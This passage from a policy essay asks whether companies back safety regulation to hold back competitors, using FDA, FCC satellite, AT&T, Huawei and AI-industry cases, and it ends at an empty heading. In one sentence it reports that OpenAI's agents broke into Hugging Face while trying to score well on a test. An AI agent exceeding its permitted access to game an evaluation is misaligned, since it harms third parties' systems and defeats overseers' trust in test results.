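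URL was a small company in a market that several manufacturers shared. It didn't need to lobby for a new law, because the FDA had already announced a policy that would remove competitors once one firm complied. In the models, a fixed cost usually favours large firms, but URL gained by paying it first because the rule gave the first firm to comply the market to itself for several years.

*Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs* gives colchicine as an example of the Unapproved Drugs Initiative's unintended consequences. But colchicine is only one drug, and its price increase was very large, so we can't infer from it how much the initiative typically raised prices or whether it caused shortages.

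### The 1962 drug amendments

Most drug regulation has not given small firms an opportunity like URL's. In 1962 Congress required manufacturers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated how FDA regulation affected companies with different research budgets. Research productivity might have fallen anyway, so Thomas used the trend in the United Kingdom to estimate what would have happened in the United States without the change in rules.

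The smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest apparently benefited, because they gained sales as competition weakened. Small companies had fewer products to spread the cost of trials and the risk of failure across. Large multinationals could also move some of their research to countries with lighter rules.

Britain, the comparison country, also tightened its drug controls in the 1960s, so Thomas's estimates are better evidence of what the additional American rules did than of the effect of drug regulation in general. The estimates show who gained, but not whether the largest companies had asked for the rules in order to hurt their rivals.

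Research productivity also doesn't measure patients' health. A small company's output would fall if it stopped developing drugs that didn't work, but patients would lose nothing. Its output would also fall if it gave up on a useful drug because it couldn't afford the trials, and then patients would lose a treatment. Deciding whether the 1962 rules were worth having requires estimating how often each happened.

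### Safety petitions against generic drugs

Brand-name drug companies, which lead their markets, have also used safety arguments to hold back smaller or newer competitors. In the 1970s the FDA created the citizen petition to let anyone raise a concern about food, drugs or the agency's rules. When a brand-name drug is about to lose its monopoly, its manufacturer can file a petition arguing, for instance, that the FDA should require more tests before it approves a cheaper generic copy.

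*Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017) reviewed petitions filed between 2000 and 2012 and found "widespread, strategic use" of them to hold off competition, according to Drug Topics' *How Drug Companies use Loopholes to Delay Generic Drug Approvals*. Companies and others filed more than twice as many petitions in 2012 as in 2003.

The FDA rejects most of these petitions. *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* cites a count by Michael Carrier and Carl Minniti, who found that the agency denied 92% of petitions against pending generics from 2011 to 2015. The rate for 2001 to 2010 was 81%. A petition can still be worth filing. If a drug sells $1 billion a year, delaying a generic by a month could save the brand-name company up to $83 million in sales. Petitions costing $1 million each could then pay for themselves even if only one in fifty caused a month's delay.

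A high rejection rate suggests that most of these petitions did not identify a safety problem that justified what the company wanted. It is weaker evidence about motive, because the FDA might reject an honest petition if it has already dealt with the concern or if the evidence is weak. Some petitions it grants, in whole or in part, may protect patients from a generic that doesn't work the same way as the original. Safety probably improved in a few cases, but in most the main effect of any delay was that patients and insurers paid the higher price for longer.

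Congress gave the FDA a way to deal with the worst petitions in 2007. Under section 505(q) of the federal drug law, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, explains, the agency may deny a petition at any point if it meets two conditions:

- The petitioner's primary purpose was to delay the approval of another company's application.
- The petition does not "on its face" raise valid scientific or regulatory issues.

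The second condition is important because almost any brand-name company has a reason to want delay. If motive alone were enough, the FDA could dismiss a warning about a dangerous generic because it came from a competitor. But if the FDA had to consider every argument at length regardless of motive, companies could cause delays with worthless arguments.

A 2016 FDA rule requires petitioners to certify when they first learned of the information they are relying on, which makes it harder for a company to withhold a safety concern until a generic is nearly ready. The rule also bars the agency from delaying a generic because of a petition unless the delay is "necessary to protect the public health" (GaBI Online's *Delaying generics using citizen petitions*).

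Petitions have since become less common. The FDA said in its report for the 2021 fiscal year that the number had been falling for several years, and that its 2019 guidance on how it would judge petitions may have contributed. In the 2022 fiscal year it received seven petitions covered by section 505(q). It concluded that one, which arrived on 8 November 2021, was mainly an attempt at delay and raised no valid issue. The agency denied that petition 37 days after receiving it and referred the matter to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.

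## Case histories from telecoms

Companies also bring safety petitions against each other at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites and regulates telephone networks. In the best-documented recent case, a satellite company that was falling behind had an obvious interest in delaying its rival, but it also asked a fair question that the FCC hadn't answered.

### Viasat's petition against Starlink

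Viasat sells internet access from a few large satellites about 36,000 km up, where they stay above the same point on Earth. SpaceX built its Starlink service from thousands of small satellites in low orbits, which shortened the signal delay. Viasat's technology fell behind before its sales did. In 2020 it still had several hundred thousand American subscribers, while Starlink was only starting public tests.

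In April 2020 SpaceX asked the FCC to let it lower the planned orbits of 2,814 satellites from above 1,100 km to between 540 and 570 km. In July Viasat opposed the change, and in December it asked for a review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which makes federal agencies study significant environmental effects before they act. NEPA doesn't forbid harmful projects, so a review would probably have cost SpaceX little money, but it could have delayed the launches. Since 1986 the FCC had excluded nearly all its decisions from such reviews, unless someone showed in detail that a particular decision might have a significant effect.

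Viasat argued that rockets emit chemicals that deplete the ozone layer, and that aluminium satellites turn into aluminium oxide when they burn up in the atmosphere. In its order, which Viasat (2021) attached to its notice of appeal, the FCC replied that the Federal Aviation Administration had already studied SpaceX's launches and found no significant impact. It also found Viasat's evidence on burning satellites insufficient to require a study. This second answer is less convincing, because a study would have been meant to get better evidence. In 2023 the atmospheric chemist Daniel Murphy and colleagues found metals from burnt-up spacecraft in about a tenth of the larger sulphuric acid particles they sampled in the stratosphere. They didn't know what effect the metals would have.

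Viasat's claim about falling debris was weaker. The company pointed out that 10% to 40% of a satellite's mass generally survives re-entry, but SpaceX had designed its satellites to burn up completely and had checked the design with NASA's software.

Viasat also objected that the satellites would brighten the night sky. SpaceX said it had dimmed them from an average magnitude of 4.99 to 6.48. Higher magnitudes are fainter, so this change would make the satellites about a quarter as bright as before. SpaceX was aiming for magnitude 7, which is too faint for most people to see. The American Astronomical Society, which had no commercial stake, preferred the lower orbits because satellites there spend less of the night in sunlight, although they look brighter. Viasat replied correctly that having fewer satellites would be better still, though this would also have benefited Viasat as a competitor.

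### The collision risk

As Viasat (2020) argued, putting thousands of satellites into one altitude band could cause collisions whose fragments stay in orbit for decades or longer. The FCC considered this argument under its orbital debris rules and took it more seriously than the rest of the petition.

A working satellite can dodge. SpaceX moved its satellites whenever the chance of a collision was above 1 in 100,000, while most operators wait until it reaches 1 in 10,000. The FCC therefore treated the risk from working satellites as zero, although several companies objected that tiny risks could add up across such a large fleet. A dead satellite can't dodge, and by April 2021 SpaceX had lost control of 20 of its 1,383 satellites, or about 1.5%, not counting prototypes. The FCC put the chance that a dead satellite would hit something before falling out of orbit at about 1 in 10,000. It expected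 SpaceX to launch 10,000 to 15,000 satellites over its 15-year licence, including replacements. At the upper end, the chance of a collision was roughly

15,000 × 1.5% × 1/10,000 = 0.0225

or 1 in 44. With 10,000 launches and a failure rate of 0.5%, it was 1 in 200.

The FCC approved the change in April 2021 with conditions. SpaceX must report twice a year on its near misses and failed satellites. If it loses control of three satellites within a year, it must explain why, and the FCC can restrict further launches. Viasat was one of the companies that had asked for continued monitoring, so its petition may have improved the licence even though the FCC rejected most of what it wanted.

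The FCC also agreed with Viasat that it should judge SpaceX's new plan on its own, rather than against the higher orbits, because it had approved those only provisionally. SpaceX had wanted credit for making its fleet safer, since a dead satellite at 550 km falls out of orbit within about five years, while one above 1,100 km can stay up for centuries.

Another condition came from Amazon, which was planning a constellation just above Starlink's and hadn't yet launched a satellite. Amazon asked the FCC to keep Starlink at or below 580 km, and SpaceX had said it would accept that limit, according to SpaceNews. Via Satellite's *FCC Approves SpaceX Request to Lower Starlink’s Altitude* (2021) quoted an Amazon spokesperson who called the decision "a positive outcome" that addressed the company's main concerns. The limit helped Amazon, but it also kept two large fleets apart and made failed Starlink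 satellites fall sooner. Viasat complained that the FCC had in effect split the orbits from 510 to 640 km between SpaceX and Amazon.

### Whether a competitor can bring the claim

Viasat's competitive interest was clear. SpaceX (2020) told the FCC that "Viasat's newfound environmentalism only extends to SpaceX", because Viasat hadn't addressed the same issues in its own application to launch hundreds of satellites. When Viasat appealed against the FCC's decision in May 2021, it listed "competitive injury" among its reasons. The appeals court declined in July to halt SpaceX's launches while it heard the case, according to the timeline in Law360's *Viasat, Inc. v. FCC*.

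Judge Katsas (2022) explained in *Viasat, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* why the court would not consider the environmental claim. Anyone suing under NEPA must show an actual or imminent injury of the kind the law protects against. Viasat had only one satellite near Starlink's orbits. Debris would hit it only if a SpaceX satellite collided with something else and a large enough fragment then reached Viasat's satellite without anyone avoiding it. The court found this too speculative. Viasat's higher operating costs and loss of business to SpaceX were more likely, but they were economic injuries, which NEPA doesn't cover. The Balance Group, an environmental organisation, had appealed alongside Viasat, but it failed to show that the decision had harmed it or that it had members in the usual sense.

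The court therefore never decided whether the FCC should have reviewed Starlink's environmental effects. It wasn't penalising Viasat for being a competitor, since in the same case it fully considered and rejected a complaint that DISH, another competitor, made about radio interference. Still, the NEPA test excludes the companies that can best afford satellite engineers and lawyers, unless they can show an environmental injury of their own. The FDA, by contrast, can't dismiss a drug petition for its motive alone.

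The International Dark-Sky Association, which campaigns against light pollution and has no satellite business, later challenged the licence for a newer SpaceX system on similar grounds and got further than Viasat had. In an opinion by Judge Rao (2024), the court upheld the licence as lawful and reasonably explained. The ruling counts against Viasat's legal argument, but a court can find an agency's explanation adequate without determining whether satellites pollute the atmosphere.

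The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had meanwhile looked at the FCC's exemption. Two senators, Tammy Duckworth and Brian Schatz, requested the audit after a congressional staffer passed on an independent paper about it, according to Scientific American's *Satellite Constellations Could Harm the Environment, New Watchdog Report Says*. The auditors found, in GAO's *Satellite Licensing* (2022), that the FCC had never documented why an exemption from 1986 should cover constellations of thousands of satellites. They recommended that the FCC do three things:

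- Review whether licensing large constellations normally has significant environmental effects, and document the result.
- Set a schedule for re-examining the exemption.
- Publish what it considers when deciding whether a case is exceptional enough to need a review.

The FCC agreed to all three but had completed none by mid-2026. On 1 October 2026, SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026) reported that the FCC had instead voted to exempt satellite licensing from review. The FCC had earlier proposed excluding operations in space on the grounds that they take place outside US territory. That reasoning might settle whether NEPA applies, but not how the satellites affect the atmosphere and the night sky. GAO's audit shows that people with no stake in satellite internet also thought the FCC should have looked into the harm Viasat alleged, though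 it doesn't show that Viasat was right about it.

### Amazon and the million satellites

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to launch up to one million satellites that would serve as data centres, at altitudes starting at 500 km (FCC 2026). Musk had been behind in AI when he signed the 2023 pause letter, but he was far ahead in satellites. SpaceX was operating more than 10,000, while Amazon planned only 3,232 for its constellation, now called Amazon Leo. Amazon also rents out computing power from data centres on the ground, so it had a second business to protect.

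Amazon Leo (2026) asked the FCC to reject SpaceX's application as incomplete. SpaceX had given technical details for only three representative satellites. It hadn't estimated the risk of collision with other fleets or shown how much fuel its satellites would reserve for avoiding collisions and leaving orbit. Amazon calculated that even if SpaceX safely disposed of 99% of the satellites, 10,000 would remain. It also warned that other companies' rockets would have to get through a "wall" of satellites, making SpaceX the "gatekeeper to space".

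The safety question appears to have been serious, judging by the method the FCC used in 2021. If each of 10,000 dead satellites had a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting something, the expected number of collisions would be one, compared with at most 0.0225 for the fleet the FCC approved that year. The true figure could be much higher, because many of the new satellites would orbit above 700 km, where dead ones stay up far longer, and each replacement would add to the risk.

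SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) dismissed competitors' objections as anticompetitive. SpaceX calculated that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km, counting each orbit as a tube one kilometre wide. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody else would have room, but a poor one to concerns about collisions, because a dead satellite drifts out of its tube.

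SpaceX also accused Amazon of contradicting itself by arguing both that the satellites would never fly and that they would crowd out competitors. But the two claims are compatible, since other companies might have to plan around a fleet even if it never launches. The FCC normally discourages applications for fleets that won't be built by setting launch deadlines and requiring a bond. Amazon pointed out that SpaceX had defended both rules that same January before asking the FCC to waive them for its own million satellites.

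Five days after Amazon filed its petition, the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, replied on X that Amazon would miss its own launch deadline by roughly 1,000 satellites and should focus on that "rather than spending their time and resources filing petitions". Amazon was late, but that had no bearing on whether a million satellites would collide. In June the FCC waived Amazon's deadline over SpaceX's opposition but imposed a 20-month spectrum penalty, according to Space Daily's *The FCC just gave Amazon a pass on its Kuiper deadline* (2026).

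Some of the other objectors had no competing business. In July the nonprofit law group Earthjustice, representing environmental and scientific organisations, asked the FCC to pause all applications for orbital data centres and review their combined effects (Morgan Lewis' *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test* (2026)).

The FCC approved SpaceX's plan on 25 November 2026. It found the plan compliant with its debris rules and dismissed environmental concerns as outside its authority, according to ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). Amazon had wanted the full Commission to decide, but the approval has the document number of a staff-level order.

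Amazon did get part of what it wanted on deadlines. SpaceX must launch its first satellite by November 2033, half by November 2038 and all by November 2040, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). These terms are generous, since the FCC gave SpaceX twelve years to launch half its constellation and originally gave Amazon six. One satellite is enough to meet the first deadline, so other companies may spend years planning around a fleet that never arrives. To finish on time, SpaceX would have to launch an average of about 71,000 satellites a year, nearly 16 times as many as the world launched in 2025.

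### AT&T and "harm to the network"

On the American telephone network, the leader used safety arguments against smaller competitors. For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the country's local telephone service and nearly all its long-distance service, and it also made the telephones. Its terms of service prohibited customers from attaching any device that AT&T hadn't supplied. AT&T said other companies' equipment could injure its repair workers or spoil the service for everyone. It applied the ban even to the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that people nearby couldn't overhear. The FCC supported AT&T, but an appeals court overruled the commission in 1956.

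Thomas Carter, a Texas businessman, sold a device called the Carterfone that connected two-way radios to the telephone network, so that someone on a remote oilfield could talk to someone at home. The user laid an ordinary telephone handset in a cradle, and no wire joined the device to AT&T's line. In its *Carterfone* decision of 1968, the FCC found that the device did no harm and that AT&T's ban was unreasonable. AT&T could still forbid equipment that damaged the network, but it could no longer ban all other companies' equipment on the assumption that it would cause damage.

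AT&T then allowed other companies' equipment, but only if customers connected it through a protective device rented from AT&T. Customers who used AT&T's own telephones didn't need one. The rental raised only competitors' costs, so AT&T had a reason to require the device whether or not it protected anything.

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the danger was real, and in 1970 the academy's panel reported that it was. Badly designed equipment could put dangerous voltages on the line, send signals strong enough to disturb other calls, or disrupt call routing and billing equipment. The panel thought that either AT&T's protective devices or a programme of technical standards and equipment certification would be an acceptable way to prevent this. So AT&T was right about the hazard, but it didn't have to control the remedy.

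In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration programme, which took full effect later that decade after AT&T's allies among the state regulators lost in court. A manufacturer had to show that its equipment stayed within published limits on things like voltage and signal strength. Once the FCC had registered the equipment, customers could plug it in without asking AT&T or renting anything from it. AT&T's own new telephones had to meet the same limits. Americans later connected millions of answering machines, fax machines and modems without causing the widespread damage AT&T had warned of.

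Registration worked partly because engineers could test a telephone on a bench before anyone used it. Collisions in orbit are harder to test for, but the FCC could still hold every constellation to the same limit on total collision risk. In 2021 it was considering how to assess that risk for large constellations in general. Under a common limit, Amazon would have less reason to attack SpaceX's application in particular, and Amazon's own satellites would have to meet the limit too.

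### MCI and the dominant carrier

MCI, a much smaller long-distance company, benefited from rules that restrained AT&T for reasons of competition, not safety. From 1980 the FCC treated AT&T as the "dominant" carrier. AT&T had to publish its prices in advance and justify them, while the FCC gradually freed smaller carriers from these duties. MCI could therefore see AT&T's price cuts coming and prepare a response.

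AT&T challenged the exemption for smaller carriers, and MCI defended it as far as the Supreme Court, which ruled for AT&T in 1994. But MCI wanted the option to file its prices when that was useful, not simply the lightest possible regulation. In 1985 it had won a case against an FCC order that prohibited smaller carriers from filing their prices at all.

The FCC's dominant-carrier rules are good evidence that a trailing company will fight for a leader-only rule, but weaker evidence about safety rules. The FCC singled out AT&T because a company that controls a market can overcharge customers or drive out competitors in ways a small company can't, so the problem was market leadership itself. A leader-only safety rule needs a separate argument that the leader's product is more dangerous. The case for the rules also weakened as AT&T's market share fell from about 90% in 1984 to less than 60%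 a decade later, and the FCC lifted them in 1995.

### Ericsson and the ban on Huawei

A trailing company may also oppose a rule that would remove its strongest competitor. In October 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator barred mobile operators from using equipment from two Chinese companies, Huawei and ZTE, in their new 5G networks, and gave them until the start of 2025 to remove any they had already installed. Sweden's armed forces and security service had advised that the Chinese state could use such equipment for spying or sabotage.

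Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, ahead of Sweden's Ericsson. The ban should have helped Ericsson win business at home. But Ericsson's chief executive, Börje Ekholm, told the *Financial Times* that the ban restricted free competition and could delay 5G. The newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* later reported that he had also messaged Sweden's trade minister, urging the government to get the decision changed.

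China had warned that the ban could hurt Swedish companies, and Ericsson sold far more in China than in Sweden. Suppose a company makes 1% of its sales at home and 8% in China. Even if a ban on its rival doubled its home sales, its total sales would fall if it lost more than an eighth of its Chinese sales. Ericsson's fear proved realistic. In July 2021, a few weeks after a Swedish court upheld the ban, Ericsson won only about 2% of a large Chinese 5G contract, down from about 11% in the previous round.

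Ekholm may also have sincerely believed in open markets. But a policymaker who looked only at Sweden would have thought he was arguing against his own company's interest, and so might have found him unusually credible. His opposition was very weak evidence of whether Huawei's equipment was dangerous. The security service had evidence on that question but kept much of it secret, so outsiders still can't easily judge whether the ban did more good than harm.

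## What AI companies backed when they were ahead and when they were behind

Several AI companies have changed places in the race since 2023, so one can compare a company's stance on safety rules when it was behind and when it was ahead. If companies back rules mainly to slow the leaders, their support should fade as they catch up.

The table lists well-documented public positions, with comparable test scores from around each date where they exist. The 2023 scores are from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The 2024 scores are from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and most come from the comparison xAI published with its Grok-2 model that August. The 2025 scores are from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines several benchmarks. Small gaps mean little, and all the scores are for released models only.

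For 2026 the table relies on what competitors and critics said at the time. In July Musk conceded that nobody had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and that he had been "clearly wrong" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). Karpf also judged that Anthropic was winning in a September critique of Amodei (2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*).

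| Company | Date | Position then | Proposal | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 2023 | Ahead (MMLU 86%) | Licences for the most capable models | Proposed |
| OpenAI | Aug 2024 | Near the front (GPQA 54%) | California's SB 1047 | Opposed |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | Near the front (index 70) | Government approval before release | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Sept 2026 | Near the front | Pacing | Backed |
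| Anthropic | Mar 2023 | Behind | Six-month pause | Did not sign |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Behind (MMLU 79%) | Compulsory testing and audits | Backed |
| Anthropic | Aug 2024 | Near the front (GPQA 60%) | SB 1047, as amended | Leaned in favour |
| Anthropic | Sept 2025 | Near the front | California's SB 53 | Backed |
| Anthropic | Sept 2026 | Ahead | Pacing | Proposed |
| Anthropic | Nov 2026 | Near the front | Federal law on frontier AI | Proposed |
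| Google | June 2023 | Behind (MMLU 78%) | A new AI regulator | Opposed |
| Google | Aug 2024 | Behind (GPQA 46%) | SB 1047 | Opposed |
| Google | July 2025 | Near the front (index 70) | EU code of practice | Signed |
| Google | Sept 2026 | Near the front | White House Accord | Signed |
| Meta | Aug 2024 | Behind (GPQA 51%) | SB 1047 | Opposed |
| Meta | July 2025 | Behind | EU code of practice | Refused |
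| Meta | Sept 2026 | Behind | White House Accord | Signed |
| xAI | Mar 2023 | Behind (no model yet) | Six-month pause | Musk signed |
| xAI | Aug 2024 | Near the front (GPQA 56%) | SB 1047 | Musk backed |
| xAI | July 2025 | Ahead (index 73) | EU code of practice | Signed the safety chapter only |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | Sept 2026 | Behind | Pacing | Musk backed |
| Microsoft | May 2023 | Ahead, through OpenAI | Licences for the most capable models | Backed |
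| Microsoft | July 2025 | Behind with its own models | EU code of practice | Signed |
| Mistral | Nov 2023 | Behind (MMLU 60%) | EU duties for general-purpose models | Opposed |
| Mistral | July 2025 | Behind | EU code of practice | Signed |
| DeepSeek | Dec 2024 | Behind (GPQA 59%, OpenAI 76%) | Voluntary Chinese safety commitments | Signed |

SB 1047 is the most direct comparison because five of these companies or their chief executives took positions on the same binding bill in the same summer. The two that favoured it, Anthropic and xAI, ranked first and second of the five by released models. If companies backed safety rules because they were behind, the supporters should have been the lowest-ranked companies. If support were unrelated to rank, the two supporters would still hold the top two places one time in ten.

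But on 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored about 73% on GPQA. OpenAI's managers presumably knew in August roughly what it could do. If that model counts, OpenAI was ahead and opposed the bill, while the next two companies favoured it, as we would expect if trailing companies back rules that would slow their rivals. Whether the five companies fit that pattern therefore depends on whether unreleased models count.

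### Musk's record

Musk warned about AI before he had a company that could gain from slowing it. In August 2014 he called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and in October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he was inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He co-founded OpenAI more than a year later. When he urged US state governors in July 2017 to regulate AI before a disaster, he had a stake, because OpenAI was then well behind Google.

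Witnesses in Musk's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI described how he reacted to being behind. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from the trial, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that at the February 2018 meeting where Musk announced he was leaving, Musk said that he wouldn't work on safety and that catching up was the most important thing. Josh Achiam, another OpenAI employee, testified that Musk seemed to want to race because he feared what somebody else would do with the technology. When Achiam objected that this was unsafe, Musk called him a "jackass".

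Both witnesses, Brockman and Achiam, had reasons to make Musk look bad. Musk was suing Brockman, whose stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, and Achiam had a stake worth more than $50 million. If their testimony was accurate, though, falling behind made Musk want to build faster.

Musk's X.AI was about two weeks old when the pause letter came out in March 2023, and he was also buying hardware. *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (Metz and McBride, 2023) cites an April *Financial Times* report that he had acquired thousands of Nvidia processors for a new AI company. IndustryWeek cited an earlier report that described such purchases as part of an AI project at Twitter. When Musk launched xAI publicly in July, the investor Reid Hoffman told Metz and McBride that he looked "a little bit askance" at someone signing a pause letter while speeding up his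 own effort.

The pause would barely have slowed xAI. Its first model, Grok-1, came out in November 2023 and scored 73% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86%. A six-month pause would have ended before xAI could train anything the pause covered. Hoffman had conflicting interests. His start-up Inflection AI was also behind GPT-4, so it stood to gain from the pause he criticised, but he sat on the board of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

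In June 2023 Musk told a conference in Paris that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). At xAI's launch the next month, he said he would still stop work on superintelligence if he could, but that he would try to build it well because stopping wasn't realistic. If he expected no pause, he can't have signed in the hope of delaying OpenAI, but he also gave up nothing by signing, so his signature is weak evidence that he was sincere.

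Musk's support for SB 1047 is harder to explain as a move against rivals, because the bill would probably have covered xAI's own next large model. On 26 August 2024 he called it "a tough call" but wrote that California should probably pass the bill. xAI was then bringing about 100,000 new chips into service in Memphis. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they would together reach the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI, may also have influenced Musk. He directs the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored the bill.

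xAI has resisted other rules. In July 2025 it signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, and objected to the copyright chapter. That December it sued California over a law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing that this would expose trade secrets. Neither rule is mainly about catastrophes, so Musk could consistently oppose them while backing SB 1047. They would also have given xAI's rivals some idea of how it trains its models.

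Musk's company, xAI, hasn't been noticeably more careful than its competitors. In July 2025, when Grok 4 briefly topped Artificial Analysis's index, xAI released it without the safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish with a new model. At the trial, Musk agreed that any for-profit AI company, including xAI, creates a safety risk.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, spent hours questioning Musk about his motives. He implied that Musk's worries about safety grew "whenever someone else had the wheel", in the words of Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Musk had testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI, and Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said the meeting was about AI safety.

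On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. The verdict was based on the filing deadline, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission or why Musk sued.

In September, Musk responded to Amodei's call for a slowdown by saying "Dario is right" (Bates, 2026). Musk had already conceded that Anthropic was ahead. In the race models, slowing every company equally hurts a follower slightly on balance, unless the follower can copy the leader or build up computing power in the meantime. xAI might have gained through computing power, since it owned a great deal of it.

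Over twelve years, Musk has backed restraint when he had no AI company, when his company had no model, when it was among the leaders and when it was behind. A long-standing fear of AI explains this more easily than a competitive strategy does. But he also built as fast as he could whenever he had a laboratory. Achiam's testimony may explain both. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous, and trusts himself with it more than he trusts others, has reason to build it quickly and to want everyone else to stop.

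### Anthropic behind and ahead

Anthropic's position on slowing down was the opposite of what one would expect from a trailing company trying to hold back the leader. In March 2023 its model Claude was less capable than GPT-4, so the proposed pause would have let the company catch up with OpenAI, but Amodei didn't sign the proposal. In April TechCrunch reported on a document for investors in which Anthropic planned a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic also predicted in the document that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Amodei called for a slowdown only in 2026, when Anthropic was ahead.

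Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers couldn't have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to score well on a test.

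These reasons are plausible, and many people with no financial stake in Anthropic found the same events alarming. But they also serve the interests of a company that is ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and his company had the most commercial advantage to lose. Between 2023 and 2026, AI became more dangerous and Anthropic took the lead, so we can't tell from the company's record which change led it to shift its position.

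Anthropic's support for testing has been steadier. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that the law should require testing and audits of powerful new models, and he still proposed this in November 2026. In 2018, before Anthropic existed, he gave Achiam a golden donkey trophy after the row with Musk. According to KTVU, it was inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety".

In between, Anthropic changed how much it wanted from legislators. In July 2024 it asked California to remove from SB 1047 the state's power to punish a company before any harm had happened. After legislators weakened the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. In January 2026 he still thought that "the right place to start is with transparency legislation", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By November he wanted the government to be able to block a model's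 training. Anthropic was near the front throughout those ten months, so the Hugging Face attack and the faster pace of research explain the last shift better than a change in rank does.

#### The pause commitments

In September 2023, while it was behind OpenAI, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures did not keep up with the models' capabilities. The promise bound only Anthropic, so it could not have slowed a rival. In February 2026, when Anthropic was near the front, it dropped the promise. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. *TIME* reported that under the new policy Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it led the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

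Under the new policy, whether Anthropic stops depends on whether it is ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's model partly supports this, because in it the danger depends only on the leader's position, so a follower that stops makes nobody safer. Critics can reply that the policy also lets Anthropic keep going whenever stopping would make it lose the race. The policy is also hard for outsiders to enforce, since Anthropic decides whether it is ahead.

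Nine months later, Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei called the delay very substantial, and if Anthropic's lead was three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. But Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate may be slightly too low. Much of the progress comes from Anthropic's other research, which continues during the delay.

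Outsiders also can't easily tell how much the delay set Anthropic back. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another pointed out that it had moved many researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to dismiss as convenient timing. Michael Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, noted in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to do serious damage, although other news may have moved the price too.

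Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait is also less than a quarter as long as the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require. That gap doesn't by itself show that he is using the law against rivals. A leader who sincerely wanted a long wait for everyone would also adopt a short one for itself, because a company that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

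On 2 June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all welcomed an executive order from President Trump on reviewing frontier models. Two days later, Anthropic proposed that leading companies work out a way to pause together. Two of its senior staff wrote that without coordination, a slowdown could let the "least cautious" developers catch up. The day before Anthropic's proposal, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). Both companies were preparing to go public.

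The two companies moved closer together in July. Signatories of a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many of them did not want a pause. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

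Zhao's signature is notable because Meta was behind and had opposed earlier rules. But he signed as an individual, and the statement asked for tools that governments might use later. Supporting it was a much smaller step for Meta than backing a limit on its own training runs would have been.

Amodei published his essay on September 12. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that Musk agreed within hours, and so did Altman, who promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access. The leader, its closest rival and a company further behind had all endorsed the same idea, but the idea was still vague enough for each to imagine a version that suited it. Amodei hadn't yet said, for instance, how long a company should wait between models or which companies would have to wait.

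#### The White House Accord

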